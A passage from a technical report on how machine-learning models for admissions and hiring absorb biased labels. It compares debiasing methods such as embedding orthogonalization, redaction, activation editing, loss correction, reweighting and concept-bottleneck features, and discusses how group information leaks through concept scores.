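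No independent replication or detailed published critique appears to exist as of early December 2026. The studies of essays and standardized tests used similar features, but they come from overlapping teams and did not test biased labels. The researchers have released their analysis code and the model outputs, so others can check the statistics. Others would need the applications themselves to test whether a different language model would score them the same way, and a full replication would need another institution to share its applications.

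## Removing group information or correcting the labels instead

Developers can also try to limit the effect of biased labels without using concept features. They can keep the black-box embedding and try to remove group information from it, or keep the features as they are and correct the labels or the training objective. Isley and colleagues tested three ways of removing gender from embeddings on their admissions data: orthogonalization, redaction and marginalization. None matched the rubric features, and each fell short for a different reason.

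### Orthogonalization

Orthogonalization adjusts an embedding until it carries no information about the group. Developers often do this by finding the directions in the embedding that separate men from women and projecting them out. If this removes all the group information, the share of men π(r) is the same at every representation r, so the evaluators' deduction lowers every prediction by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking.

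Complete success also forces the school to admit men and women at equal rates, for any admissions rule and any labels:

1. If the representation is independent of gender, men and women have the same distribution of representations.
2. An admissions rule that uses only the representation divides all possible representations into "admit" and "reject". The same share of men and of women therefore falls on the "admit" side.
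3. By Bayes' rule, the share of women among those admitted is their share of applicants times their admission rate, divided by the overall admission rate. The two rates are equal, so women's share of the class equals their share of the applicants.

This is harmless if the groups are equally qualified. But suppose women make up half the applicants and are one point better on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each gender. Selecting the best fifth by true quality would give women about 67 percent of the places. A fully orthogonalized embedding would give them 50 percent, a quarter fewer places, even though the method is meant to protect them. Isley and colleagues add that the method might count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

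In the experiment, orthogonalization made each feature uncorrelated with gender, which is a weaker condition than independence. This is enough to stop ridge regression from learning the bias added to its training data, because a ridge model predicting gender from these features gives them all zero weight. A random forest could still recover gender by combining several features. The orthogonalized models admitted a lower-scoring class than the rubric models and still had moderate audit bias.

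That audit bias is possible because making the averages of real men and women equal doesn't make two versions of the same application equal. For example, a number in the embedding might rise by one when the pronouns are male and fall by one for the kinds of careers men in the pool tend to have. Its average would be the same for men and women, but swapping the pronouns would still change it by one, and the prediction would change too if the model gave the number any weight.

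### Redaction

Redaction masks signals of gender before the documents reach the embedding model. Isley and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and each applicant's name with a placeholder. The male- and female-presenting versions of an application are then identical, so the audit bias is zero by construction.

A model trained on embeddings of the redacted documents could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.3 percent (± 2.6 points), compared with 99.6 percent before redaction. Masking, like swapping gender cues, left details that merely correlate with gender, and the embedding picked up many of these faint patterns.

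In the bell-curve case used earlier, an AUC of 0.813 corresponds to an R² of about 0.29. With the experiment's largest label gap of five points, the biased labels would add about 1.5 points to the difference between men's and women's average predictions. This increase is a third of what the unredacted embedding would add, but about seven times the estimate for the rubric. Under the same assumptions as before, it would reduce women's share of the class from 50 to about 25 percent, and an audit would not detect the bias.

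A longer list of signals would help, and Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) used a trained model to extend the list in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*. Their 24,000 synthetic résumés had two sets of scores, one computed without regard to demographics and one biased by gender. They trained a model on the biased scores and measured how much each word in a biography influenced its predictions. They then deleted influential words that correlated with gender or had no apparent relevance to the task, retrained the model, and repeated the process.

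Their alternative was adversarial training. A second network is trained to predict gender from the scoring model's internal representation, while the scoring model is trained to predict scores and make gender as hard as possible to predict. Peña and colleagues report that their framework effectively prevented the models from reproducing the bias. This is direct evidence about biased labels, but the task was easy because the model lost little by ignoring most of the biography. The unbiased scores were a weighted sum of the candidate's listed competencies and job sector, and the model received the competencies separately. Real essays and letters contain qualifications that appear nowhere else, so a model that ignored most of their text could lose more.

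### Marginalization

Marginalization lets the model see gender and averages it out afterward. The developer trains a model h on the ordinary embeddings, prepares a male- and a female-presenting version of each new application, and uses

w × h(male version) + (1 − w) × h(female version),

with the same weight w for everyone. Starting from either version of an application produces the same pair of versions and hence the same average, so the audit bias is again zero.

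This can work better than redaction. In the earlier pool of mostly male economists and mostly female social workers, a model trained without names deducts 0.2 points from the economists and 0.8 from the social workers. A model trained with names can attribute the whole one-point deduction to the names and none of it to the fields. Averaging the two versions with equal weights then deducts half a point from everyone, so the social workers no longer lose more than the economists. In the admissions experiment, marginalization generally did better than orthogonalization and redaction.

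After averaging, the embedding model still admitted substantially fewer women than the rubric models and a much less academically prepared class. This happened because the baseline embedding model favored female-presenting applications. Female cues probably served as a proxy for qualifications that the embedding captured poorly, and averaging removes that proxy without adding the missing information about qualifications.

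In the earlier example, a model without data on public service adds 0.4 points for a female name, which equals the average advantage women earn through greater public service. Averaging over names with equal weights therefore rates women 0.2 points too low and men 0.2 points too high. Marginalization is safe only if every effect of gender on the predictions is unjustified. An audit can't establish that, because it produces the same result whether a preference comes from prejudice or from missing information.

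### Removing race and gender inside language models

Researchers have also tried to remove group information from the internal activations of language models, the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. This work mostly concerns bias the models already have when asked to judge candidates, rather than bias learned from an institution's labels. But it also tests whether anyone can cleanly remove race or gender from a rich representation.

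Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that instructing language models not to discriminate worked in simple tests but could fail in tests with realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

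They then edited the activations of four open models:

1. They ran each model on synthetic texts about people from two groups and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They took the difference between the two averages, scaled by how much each number normally varies, as the direction for race or gender.
3. At every layer and every word, they moved the activation along that direction to the midpoint between the groups.

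The remaining bias was usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from texts with more obvious signals of race, but the edit still worked when the only hint was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Setting the directions to zero, a cruder edit, left some models unable to give valid answers.

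In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with two smaller models. They searched for a set of directions along which swapping two applicants' values would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. For Google's Gemma 2B, they found a 500-dimensional subspace and replaced each applicant's values in it with the average over all races. This reduced their measure of bias by 57 percent in a simulated admissions task and by 38 percent in a hiring task.

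Removing the subspace entirely reduced the bias in admissions by 81 percent, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Removing a random subspace of the same size made the model reject everyone in both tasks, which is unsurprising because it removes 500 of 2,048 dimensions. The averaging learned on admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, the averaging cut the acceptance rate from about 41 to 4 percent. Results were even weaker with Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B.

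The two studies used different models, layers and methods, so it's hard to say why one edit transferred and the other did not. A developer would have to test an edit again for each new model and prompt. Testing only the decisions may not be enough, because *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals that influence hiring rates differed between demographic groups even where the models' decisions did not. A classifier trained on such activations with biased labels could use those signals.

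Edits also cover only the groups the developer thought of. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that 29 language models tended to favor female and Black candidates but penalized disabled ones. Removing the directions for race and gender probably would not remove the penalty for disabled candidates.

### Correcting the training objective

If the developer knows how often evaluators make each kind of error, they can adjust the training objective to compensate. Wang and colleagues do this for yes-or-no labels. For a given group, let e₁ be the chance that evaluators record a deserved "yes" as "no", and e₀ the chance that they record a deserved "no" as "yes". For a given prediction, let L₁ be the loss, or training penalty, if the true label is "yes", and L₀ the loss if it is "no".

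The developer sees only the recorded label and so needs two corrected losses, A for a recorded "yes" and B for a recorded "no", that average out to the right value in both cases:

(1 − e₁)A + e₁B = L₁

e₀A + (1 − e₀)B = L₀

Solving the two equations gives

A = ((1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀) / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

B = ((1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁) / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

If evaluators change 30 percent of women's deserved "yes" labels to "no" and make no other errors, then A = 1.43L₁ − 0.43L₀ and B = L₀. Of ten deserving women, seven have a recorded "yes" and three a recorded "no". Their corrected losses add up to 10L₁ − 3L₀ + 3L₀ = 10L₁, the same as if all ten labels were correct. With enough data, a model that minimizes the corrected loss on the recorded labels also minimizes the ordinary loss on the true labels.

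The method requires e₁ + e₀ to be less than 1 in each group, since otherwise the labels contain no information about the correct answer or tend to indicate its opposite. It also assumes that evaluators are as likely to reject an outstanding woman as a borderline one. The hardest part is finding the error rates. If 60 percent of women deserve a "yes" and evaluators wrongly reject 10 percent of those who do, 54 percent of women are recorded as a "yes." If the school assumes that the error rate is 30 percent, the correction raises this figure to 77 percent, and the model would then favor women. Wang and colleagues estimate the rates from the recorded data, but this requires further assumptions.

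They also adapt peer loss, a method that needs less information. For each applicant, it takes the usual loss and subtracts the loss on a mismatched pair, which combines one random applicant's features with another's label from the same group. A model gains nothing under this objective by always predicting the more common label. If half of each group truly deserves a "yes", the developer needs only the sum of each group's two error rates to scale the groups correctly. Otherwise the developer also has to tune another parameter.

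For numerical scores like the school's, the equivalent correction is to add one point to every woman's score, which is trivial once someone knows the deduction is one point.

### Fairness constraints on biased labels

A popular alternative is to constrain the model during training to treat groups alike. The equal-opportunity constraint requires the same true positive rate in every group. A developer can measure this rate only on the recorded labels, and Wang and colleagues show that enforcing the constraint on those labels can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

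Take two groups with identical applicants, one with correct labels and one with errors in both directions. A classifier that doesn't use group membership finds the same share t of truly qualified people in each group and wrongly accepts the same share u of the unqualified. In the group with errors, a fraction m of the recorded "yes" labels belong to unqualified people. The recorded true positive rate is therefore

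(1 − m)t + mu

in that group and t in the other. These are equal only if t = u, which means that the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often and is useless. A perfect classifier would violate the constraint.

The effect was milder but still substantial in real data. Wang and colleagues flipped 30 percent of women's labels at random in a census income dataset. The constraint narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 4.7 to 1.8 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 91.6 to 88.3 percent for women and from 80.4 to 73.0 percent for men, whose labels were all intact. The share of men's negative cases that the model wrongly accepted rose from 47 to 84 percent. The constraint harmed fairness in their small example described earlier, where it equalized only the recorded rates.

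Blum and Stangl reach a far more favorable conclusion because, in their model, the evaluators' only error is turning some of the disadvantaged group's deserved "yes" labels into "no". Every recorded "yes" is then genuine, so m is zero. If the evaluators also choose which of these labels to change at random, the remaining "yes" labels are a fair sample of the qualified people, and the recorded true positive rate equals the real one. The best possible rule therefore satisfies the constraint even on the biased data.

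It must also beat the other rules that satisfy the constraint, in particular rejecting everyone. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the data, η the best rule's error rate and ν the share of deserved "yes" labels that evaluators flip. Among people whom the best rule accepts, recorded "yes" labels exceed "no" labels by a fraction 1 − 2η in the advantaged group and 2(1 − η)(1 − ν) − 1 in the other. Accepting them is worthwhile if the weighted sum is positive:

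(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r(2(1 − η)(1 − ν) − 1) > 0.

With two groups of equal size, an error rate of 10 percent and half the deserved "yes" labels flipped, an unconstrained classifier would reject the entire disadvantaged group. A constrained classifier could do that only by rejecting the advantaged group too, which would reduce accuracy too much. The left side of the condition is 0.35, so the constrained classifier recovers the best rule, and it would still do so until evaluators flipped about 89 percent of those labels.

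The theorem assumes unlimited data, a classifier that can tell the groups apart, and groups with equal shares of qualified people. It does not extend to equalized odds, which additionally requires equal false positive rates, because under this kind of bias the best rule accepts qualified people whom the evaluators recorded as "no", and these count as false positives.

Which result applies to the school depends on the direction of the errors. Equal opportunity could help if prejudiced evaluators only reject deserving women. But if they also admit undeserving men, the constraint compares women with a group that includes men wrongly labeled "yes".

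### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting changes how much each example counts without changing its label. Blum and Stangl give each recorded "yes" in the disadvantaged group enough extra weight that the group's ratio of "yes" to "no" matches the advantaged group's. If half of each group is qualified and evaluators flip 30 percent of the disadvantaged group's "yes" labels to "no", that group has 35 percent "yes" and 65 percent "no", so each "yes" gets a weight of 65/35, or about 1.86.

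This corrects the bias in their model unless the data also omit some of the group's true negatives. In one of their examples, evaluators change half the deserved "yes" labels to "no", and the data omit two thirds of the true negatives. A quarter of the group's remaining labels are "yes", the same share as in the advantaged group, so the method changes nothing.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a more general assumption. They suppose that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, and that evaluators depart from them as little as possible while introducing a certain amount of unfairness. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It follows that

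biased chance of label y ∝ true chance of label y × exp(−λc(x, y)),

where c expresses the fairness criterion for an applicant x and λ is the strength of the bias. If the criterion is equal acceptance rates, this means that evaluators multiply every woman's odds of a "yes" by one constant and every man's by another.

Weighting each training example in proportion to exp(λc(x, y)) cancels the distortion. If a woman's true odds of a "yes" are 3 to 1 and evaluators halve them, her chance of a recorded "yes" is 60 percent. Counting each woman's "yes" twice as much as her "no" restores the odds to 1.2 to 0.4, or 3 to 1. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on true labels with a somewhat different mix of applicants.

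They find λ by repeatedly training a classifier, measuring how far it violates the criterion, adjusting λ in proportion, and recomputing the weights. They argue that this procedure avoids the legal objection that a developer has trained on falsified data, because it leaves every recorded label unchanged.

If the true labels don't satisfy the criterion, the method introduces its own bias. For example, if women are better qualified, choosing equal acceptance rates penalizes them, as orthogonalization does. The assumption about how evaluators err also matters. If evaluators turn 30 percent of the "yes" labels that women deserve into "no", a 90 percent chance of a "yes" falls to 63 percent, which multiplies the odds by 0.19, but a 10 percent chance falls to 7 percent, which multiplies them by 0.68. No single weight for women is right for both. The noise-corrected loss fits this kind of error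 and Jiang and Nachum's weights fit a different kind, but a school can't tell from its records which kind it has.

### Correcting labels with audit data

An audit experiment can supply some of the missing knowledge. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier study that sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The applicants' ages varied, but their qualifications were comparable by design, so the callback rates should have been equal. Employers called back 19 percent of the younger applicants and 14 percent of the middle-aged and older ones, and this gap shows how much the labels need to change.

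To decide which labels to change, they trained a random forest on the callbacks and used it to predict each applicant's chance of a callback as a younger and as an older person. The difference estimates how much being young helped that applicant. They then changed one younger applicant's "yes" to "no" and one older applicant's "no" to "yes", and repeated this until the two groups had equal callback rates. They chose the younger applicants whom youth had helped most, by this estimate. For the older applicants, the published procedure picks those with the smallest estimated advantage from being young, which seems to conflict with the stated aim of changing decisions that depended on age.

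They compared this with a common remedy, which is to delete older applicants without callbacks from the training data until the callback rates of the two age groups match. They measured the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive value means the classifier favors younger applicants.

| Random forest training data | Labels used for testing | Difference in false positive rates |
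|---|---|---|
| Older applicants deleted | Recorded | −0.031 |
| Older applicants deleted | Corrected | 0.042 |
| Labels corrected | Corrected | 0.017 |

The common remedy appeared to favor older applicants slightly when judged by the recorded labels, but it still favored younger applicants when judged by the corrected labels, with a difference of 0.095 for a neural network. Correcting the training labels reduced the random forest's disparity by 60 percent and its AUC by about one percentage point. When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the disparity was 0.049 with corrected labels and 0.133 with the common remedy.

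The same procedure corrected both the training and the test labels, so the evaluation favors the method. The classifiers were also poor, with AUCs of just under 0.6, and nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. The estimate of the total bias is the most useful part for other institutions, and it comes from random assignment rather than a model. A school could get its own estimate by giving its evaluators matched applications with different names, as long as they judge these the way they judge real applications.

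### What each method requires

Every method replaces the missing true labels with some other knowledge. The table lists the knowledge the developer needs for each method and what happens if that knowledge is wrong or incomplete.

| Method | What the developer needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalization | Each applicant's group | Equal selection rates even if qualifications differ |
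| Redaction | A list of signals to mask | Other details still reveal the group |
| Marginalization | A list of signals to swap | Loses useful stand-ins for missing qualifications |
| Editing a language model's activations | Example texts for each group | The edit stops working with a new prompt or model |
| Noise-corrected loss | Each applicant's group and each group's error rates | Wrong rates correct too much or too little |
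| Equal-opportunity constraint | Each applicant's group and the direction of the errors | Wrong "yes" labels reduce accuracy and fairness |
| Reweighting | Each applicant's group and a fairness criterion that the true labels meet | Real differences count as bias |
| Label correction from audits | An audit of the same evaluators and each applicant's group | Corrects the wrong individuals |
| Concept features | The legitimate criteria | Biased weights on those criteria |

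The admissions experiment compared its methods as alternatives, but several could be combined with concept features. Redaction is the easiest to add. If a language model scores documents without names or pronouns, these cannot affect the scores, and the remaining clues to gender matter less because the classifier receives only the concept scores. Isley and colleagues already ran their scoring on gender-neutral versions of the documents. Averaging the scores from male- and female-presenting versions would have a similar effect but require scoring each document twice.

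Orthogonalizing the concept scores is riskier because it would remove real differences in qualifications, such as stronger endorsements for women, along with the information about gender. Adversarial training of concept models is meant to remove group information more selectively.

Correcting the labels or the objective is the most promising addition, because it addresses the biased weights that concept features leave in place. In the earlier example, the one-point deduction for women lowered the apparent value of public service from 2 points to 1.8. Adding the point back to women's scores before training would restore that value to 2. The developer would need the applicants' gender only for that step, and the finished model would still use concepts alone.

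Concept features would make a mistaken correction less harmful. If the school misjudges the deduction by one point, the resulting error in the gap between men's and women's average predictions is proportional to R². By the earlier estimates, that error is about 0.9 points with the embedding and 0.04 points with the rubric.

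## Group information that leaks through concept scores

Concept features are meant to keep group information out of the model from the start, but a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose equal numbers of men and women at the school have a strong endorsement. A scorer gives a strong letter 0.9 if it describes a man and 0.8 if it describes a woman, and gives a weak letter 0.2 for a man and 0.1 for a woman. When rounded to yes or no, every score is correct and provides no information about gender, but the four unrounded values identify every applicant's gender.

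*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that tells dogs from cats using only the concepts "head" and "tail". Dogs and cats have both, but the model can use small differences in how confidently it detects them. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that classifies people as male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

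Even perfectly accurate scores can reveal gender if there are enough of them. For example, yes-or-no concepts such as "has worked for a charity" might each be true of 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men. If the answers are unrelated to one another among people of the same gender, the best guess is "woman" whenever more than half are "yes".

| Number of concepts | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|
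| 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Real concepts overlap, so the group information in them adds up more slowly than it would if they were independent. For example, people who have worked for a charity are also more likely to have volunteered, so the second answer adds little information to the first. Accurate answers like these are not strictly leakage, but a classifier can use them to reproduce biased labels in the same way.

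### Measuring leakage

A model with accurate concept scores can still have leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that got every concept and every label right on computer-generated images of shapes. When they replaced the scores with the correct concept values, one model's accuracy did not change, but the other's fell by 67 percentage points because its final layer relied on other information in the scores.

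This replacement test can reveal leakage but can't rule it out, so Parisini and colleagues also propose a direct measure, concepts-task leakage. It uses mutual information I, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy H, the uncertainty at the outset. For a concept with true value c, score ĉ and final label y, the measure is

max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)).

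Concepts-task leakage is 0 if the concept score reveals no more about the label than the true concept does, and it cannot exceed 1. Another measure, interconcept leakage, measures whether the scores of two concepts reveal more about each other than the concepts' true values do. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the loss of accuracy in the replacement test ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

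Parisini and colleagues did not study demographic groups, but replacing y with gender in their measure would give a measure of group leakage. In the endorsement example it equals 1, because gender can be predicted perfectly from the score but not at all from the true concept. To calculate it, a developer would need true concept values for a sample of applicants, perhaps from careful human readers. Group predictability is easier to measure because it requires only the scores and each person's group. However, an AUC of 0.7 for predicting gender from the scores could come from leakage or from real differences in what men and women studied.

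Their experiments also show that leakage gets worse when a score can hold more information than the concept needs. In an extreme design, each concept is a list of numbers instead of a single one, and removing up to 90 percent of the concepts for bird photographs left these models' accuracy essentially unchanged. Weak training on the concept labels, a final layer too simple for the task, and an incomplete list of concepts also make leakage worse. Leaving concepts out increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. The models in these experiments learned their scores and labels together. If a separate language model does the scoring, an incomplete list doesn't change the scores, but it makes the classifier more likely to use whatever has leaked into them.

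Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test for leakage by training several models on the same concepts and connecting the concept scorer of one to the final layer of another. If "red" means red in both, the combination should work. On a task with five classes of shapes, it always did when the concept labels had full weight in training. When that weight was cut to a hundredth, the original models were still right 99.6 percent of the time, but the combinations were right only 20.5 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. On bird photographs with full weight on the concept labels, connecting models this way lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

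This test misses leakage that all the scorers share. If every scorer rates letters about women slightly lower, the parts remain interchangeable.

Other measures also have weaknesses. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its measure depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it, and tested the measure mainly on synthetic data. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had a leakage score near zero because it predicted the label from the image and ignored its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such a bypass as a form of leakage. By that definition, the kitchen-sink model in the admissions experiment leaked by design, because it received the embedding alongside the rubric.

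### Gender in photographs of everyday actions

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that concept scores carry information about gender. Its experiments used ImSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with the action each one shows, such as "frying". The researchers kept the 200 most common actions and 20,792 images, 10,794 of men and 9,998 of women. The genders were nearly balanced overall, but the more common gender in each action made up 61.54 percent of its images on average.

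Tong and colleagues studied gender imbalance in the data and added no errors to the labels. Their results therefore show how concept models handle gender information, but not how much label bias those models learn.

The researchers asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to list the important features of each action, the things commonly seen around it, and a broader category for it. They removed long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too close to the name of an action, which left 1,976 concepts, such as "kettle", "soccer ball" and "makeup brush". They then removed concepts that matched none of the images well. CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, scored each image on each concept, and a linear layer predicted the action from the scores.

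To measure fairness, they used bias amplification, which compares a model with an equally inaccurate one whose mistakes are random:

1. Change the true action labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, judged by the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy.
2. Measure how well a predictor can guess the gender of the person in each image from these altered labels alone.
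3. Measure how well it can guess gender from the model's predicted actions.
4. Subtract the first result from the second.

For example, if guesses of gender are correct 58 percent of the time when based on the altered labels and 66 percent of the time when based on the model's predictions, the bias amplification is 8 percentage points. This means the model has linked actions to gender more strongly than the data and the model's error rate can explain.

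| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone, no training on ImSitu | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| Network trained on CLIP's embedding | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| The same network with adversarial debiasing | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Plain concept model | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Plain concept model with adversarial debiasing | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Concept model with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Concept model with top-k filter and adversarial debiasing | 42.69% | 6.29% |

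The top-k filter keeps an image's k highest concept scores and sets the others to zero. Adversarial debiasing works like the adversarial training described earlier, except that the second network receives only the model's output.

Switching from the embedding to plain concepts reduced bias amplification by only half a percentage point and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The best combination reduced bias amplification by 28 percent, but adversarial debiasing accounted for most of that reduction and had nearly the same effect on the ordinary network. The figures have no margins of error, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

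For one photograph of frying, the concepts that contributed most to the concept model's prediction were a stove, a kitchen and an oven, which made sense. But 332 concepts contributed something, and the weakest 307 together had about as much influence as the strongest eight. When the researchers used only the strongest 25, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking". Someone who read only the top of the list would have been misled about how the model reached its answer.

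### Why removing gendered concepts did not help

One remedy is to delete the concepts that reveal gender, but several of them can't be identified by name alone. To find them, Tong and colleagues trained the concept model to predict gender and looked at which concepts had the most weight. The concepts that most suggested a man included "a necktie" and "a football", but also "clay" and "a mat". Those that most suggested a woman included "a blouse" and "a nurse", but also "a goal".

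The researchers also had a language model rate how gendered each concept was, and removed the 46 rated highest. To their surprise, the retrained model was no fairer. They suspect that it inferred gender from the remaining scores. The earlier table shows how easily this can happen, since removing ten of the 101 concepts lowers the share of correct gender guesses only from 98 to 97 percent.

The way CLIP scores concepts suggests a more specific explanation. The version in this study describes each image with 512 numbers, and a concept score is essentially a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that depend on the concept's name. Two different weighted sums of two unknown numbers are enough to work out both. Similarly, a thousand concept scores are normally more than enough to reconstruct all 512 numbers, including any information they contain about gender, even after 46 scores are deleted.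 The penalty on large weights limits how fully the final layer can use this information but does not remove it.

Setting gendered concepts to zero without retraining worked slightly better, because the final layer couldn't adapt. Zeroing the 50 concepts that best predicted gender lowered bias amplification by 0.5 percentage points, and zeroing the language model's 46 lowered it by 0.3 points. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points in both cases.

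### Remedies and their costs

Rounding each score to yes or no removes the kind of leakage in the endorsement example. When Parisini and colleagues trained the concept scorer separately and rounded its scores, both of their leakage measures were close to zero. Rounding also discards detail. If a score follows a bell curve, splitting it at the midpoint lowers its correlation with the outcome by about a fifth, which is a large loss for something like a calculus grade. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc limit on information. Many rounded scores can still leak information when combined. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which even meaningless yes-or-no concepts improved a model's accuracy.

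A top-k filter keeps only the strongest concepts for each image, which discards many of the faint signals. With 30 concepts per image, accuracy was 37.5 percent, compared with about 12 percent for a model limited to about 31 concepts by a weight penalty. Keeping more concepts improved accuracy but also increased bias amplification. The filter doesn't require information about anyone's gender, so it could reduce leakage about several groups at once. But it suits objects in photographs better than a rubric, because a low rubric grade is as informative as a high one and shouldn't be set to zero.

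Sun and colleagues organize concepts in a hierarchy and supervise them with the class labels. For each class, GPT-4 lists five visible parts, such as a beak, and six descriptions of each part. A fixed table records which descriptions belong to which class, and the model's confidence in a class is the sum of the scores for its descriptions. Two classes with the same descriptions get the same total, so the model can't separate them by giving the same concepts different weights. This design is slightly less accurate on bird photographs than a model without concepts (85.98 percent versus 86.41 percent).

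When the researchers removed the most important concepts, accuracy fell faster than in an earlier concept model, which they report as evidence of reduced leakage. They tested leakage about classes rather than gender. Their method would also be risky with biased labels because it uses the class label to decide which concepts to attach to each training image. If the labels were a school's past decisions, those decisions would shape the concept scores.

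Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, start from the problem that Tong and colleagues encountered. In their method, CBDebug, the concepts that an expert rejects guide the retraining:

1. The expert marks concepts that shouldn't matter, such as "beach" and "forest" in a model that distinguishes waterbirds from land birds.
2. The model scores every training image on the marked concepts.
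3. A second classifier learns to tell the real pairs of scores and labels from randomly shuffled pairs. Its output supplies a weight for each image that makes the marked concepts roughly unrelated to the label.
4. The method blends pictures of marked concepts into some of the images with low weights and keeps their labels.
5. The model trains again on the weighted images.

Suppose half the images show waterbirds, 90 percent of waterbirds are on water, and 90 percent of land birds are on land. Waterbirds on water make up 45 percent of the images. They would make up 25 percent if species and background were unrelated, so each of these images gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5 percent, so each of those images gets a weight of 25/5, or 5.

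The next table gives results for a concept model that uses CLIP's scores. Each group combines a label with an irrelevant feature, such as waterbirds on land, and the worst group is the one on which the model is least accurate. Six people chose the concepts to remove for the bird images, and a language model chose them for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

| Model | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
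|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 8.7% |
| Concepts removed | 61.2% | 13.9% | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 66.9% | 33.2% | 79.9% | 22.2% |
| CBDebug | 73.6% | 51.9% | 68.7% | 51.3% |

Ordinary retraining replaced the deleted background concepts with other backgrounds, such as "water" and "bamboo", while retraining with CBDebug led the model to use features of the birds themselves. The improvement on CelebA came with a drop of 7.5 percentage points in average accuracy. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the worst group of birds.

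Enouen and Galhotra studied misleading correlations in data with correct labels. If a school marked gender as an undesired concept, CBDebug would weight the applications so that gender was unrelated to the recorded scores. Like other forms of reweighting, this is right only if men and women are equally qualified. The school would also have to add gender as a concept for this step, because a good rubric doesn't include it.

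### Why the admissions rubric reveals less

The 396 rubric features predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.617. Tong and colleagues don't report an AUC for their concept scores, so the two studies can't be compared directly, but the rubric's design probably helped keep its AUC low. Admissions officers chose its criteria because they matter for admission, while GPT-3 produced whatever it associated with each action, including clothing and occupations, which often differ by gender.

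The scoring method probably matters more. When a language model reads a transcript and records 3.7 for calculus, it discards almost everything else in the document. A CLIP score measures the similarity between a phrase and the whole image, so an image's score for "kettle" also depends on the person holding the kettle. Also, most of the rubric features came from transcripts, which didn't mention gender, whereas every ImSitu image showed a person.

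The AUC of 0.617 doesn't show how much of the remaining gender information is leakage and how much reflects real differences, such as in fields of study. Predicting gender from scores for the gender-neutral versions of the documents could help separate the two. Any drop in the AUC would measure leakage from names, pronouns and similar cues. Isley and colleagues produced such scores but don't report how well the scores predict gender.

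The AUC may also be low partly because there were few applications. With about 1,000 training examples, a predictor can't reliably distinguish many tiny gender differences from chance. If the 396 features were independent and each differed equally between men and women, an AUC of 0.617 from 1,000 examples would imply about 0.69 from 10,000. In the bell-curve case, that would raise the share of the label gap that reaches the predictions from about 4 to about 11 percent. Real features overlap and differ unequally, so these figures are only illustrative. But a large employer shouldn't assume its rubric would hide gender as well as this one did.

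## Bias that concept features let through

Even if concept scores contained no leakage, biased labels could distort a model, because it learns from those labels how much weight to give each concept. Isley and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. The method also fails when the list of concepts omits something important, and it prevents a developer from deliberately using group membership.

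### Distorted weights

Suppose public service truly adds one point to an applicant's quality, and 60 percent of women and 30 percent of men have done it. Men and women apply in equal numbers, and evaluators subtract two points from every woman's score. Two thirds of the applicants with public service are women, so the average deduction among them is 1.33 points. Among those without it, 36 percent are women, so the average deduction is 0.73. The difference of 0.61 reduces the apparent value of public service, so the model gives it a weight of 0.39 instead of 1.

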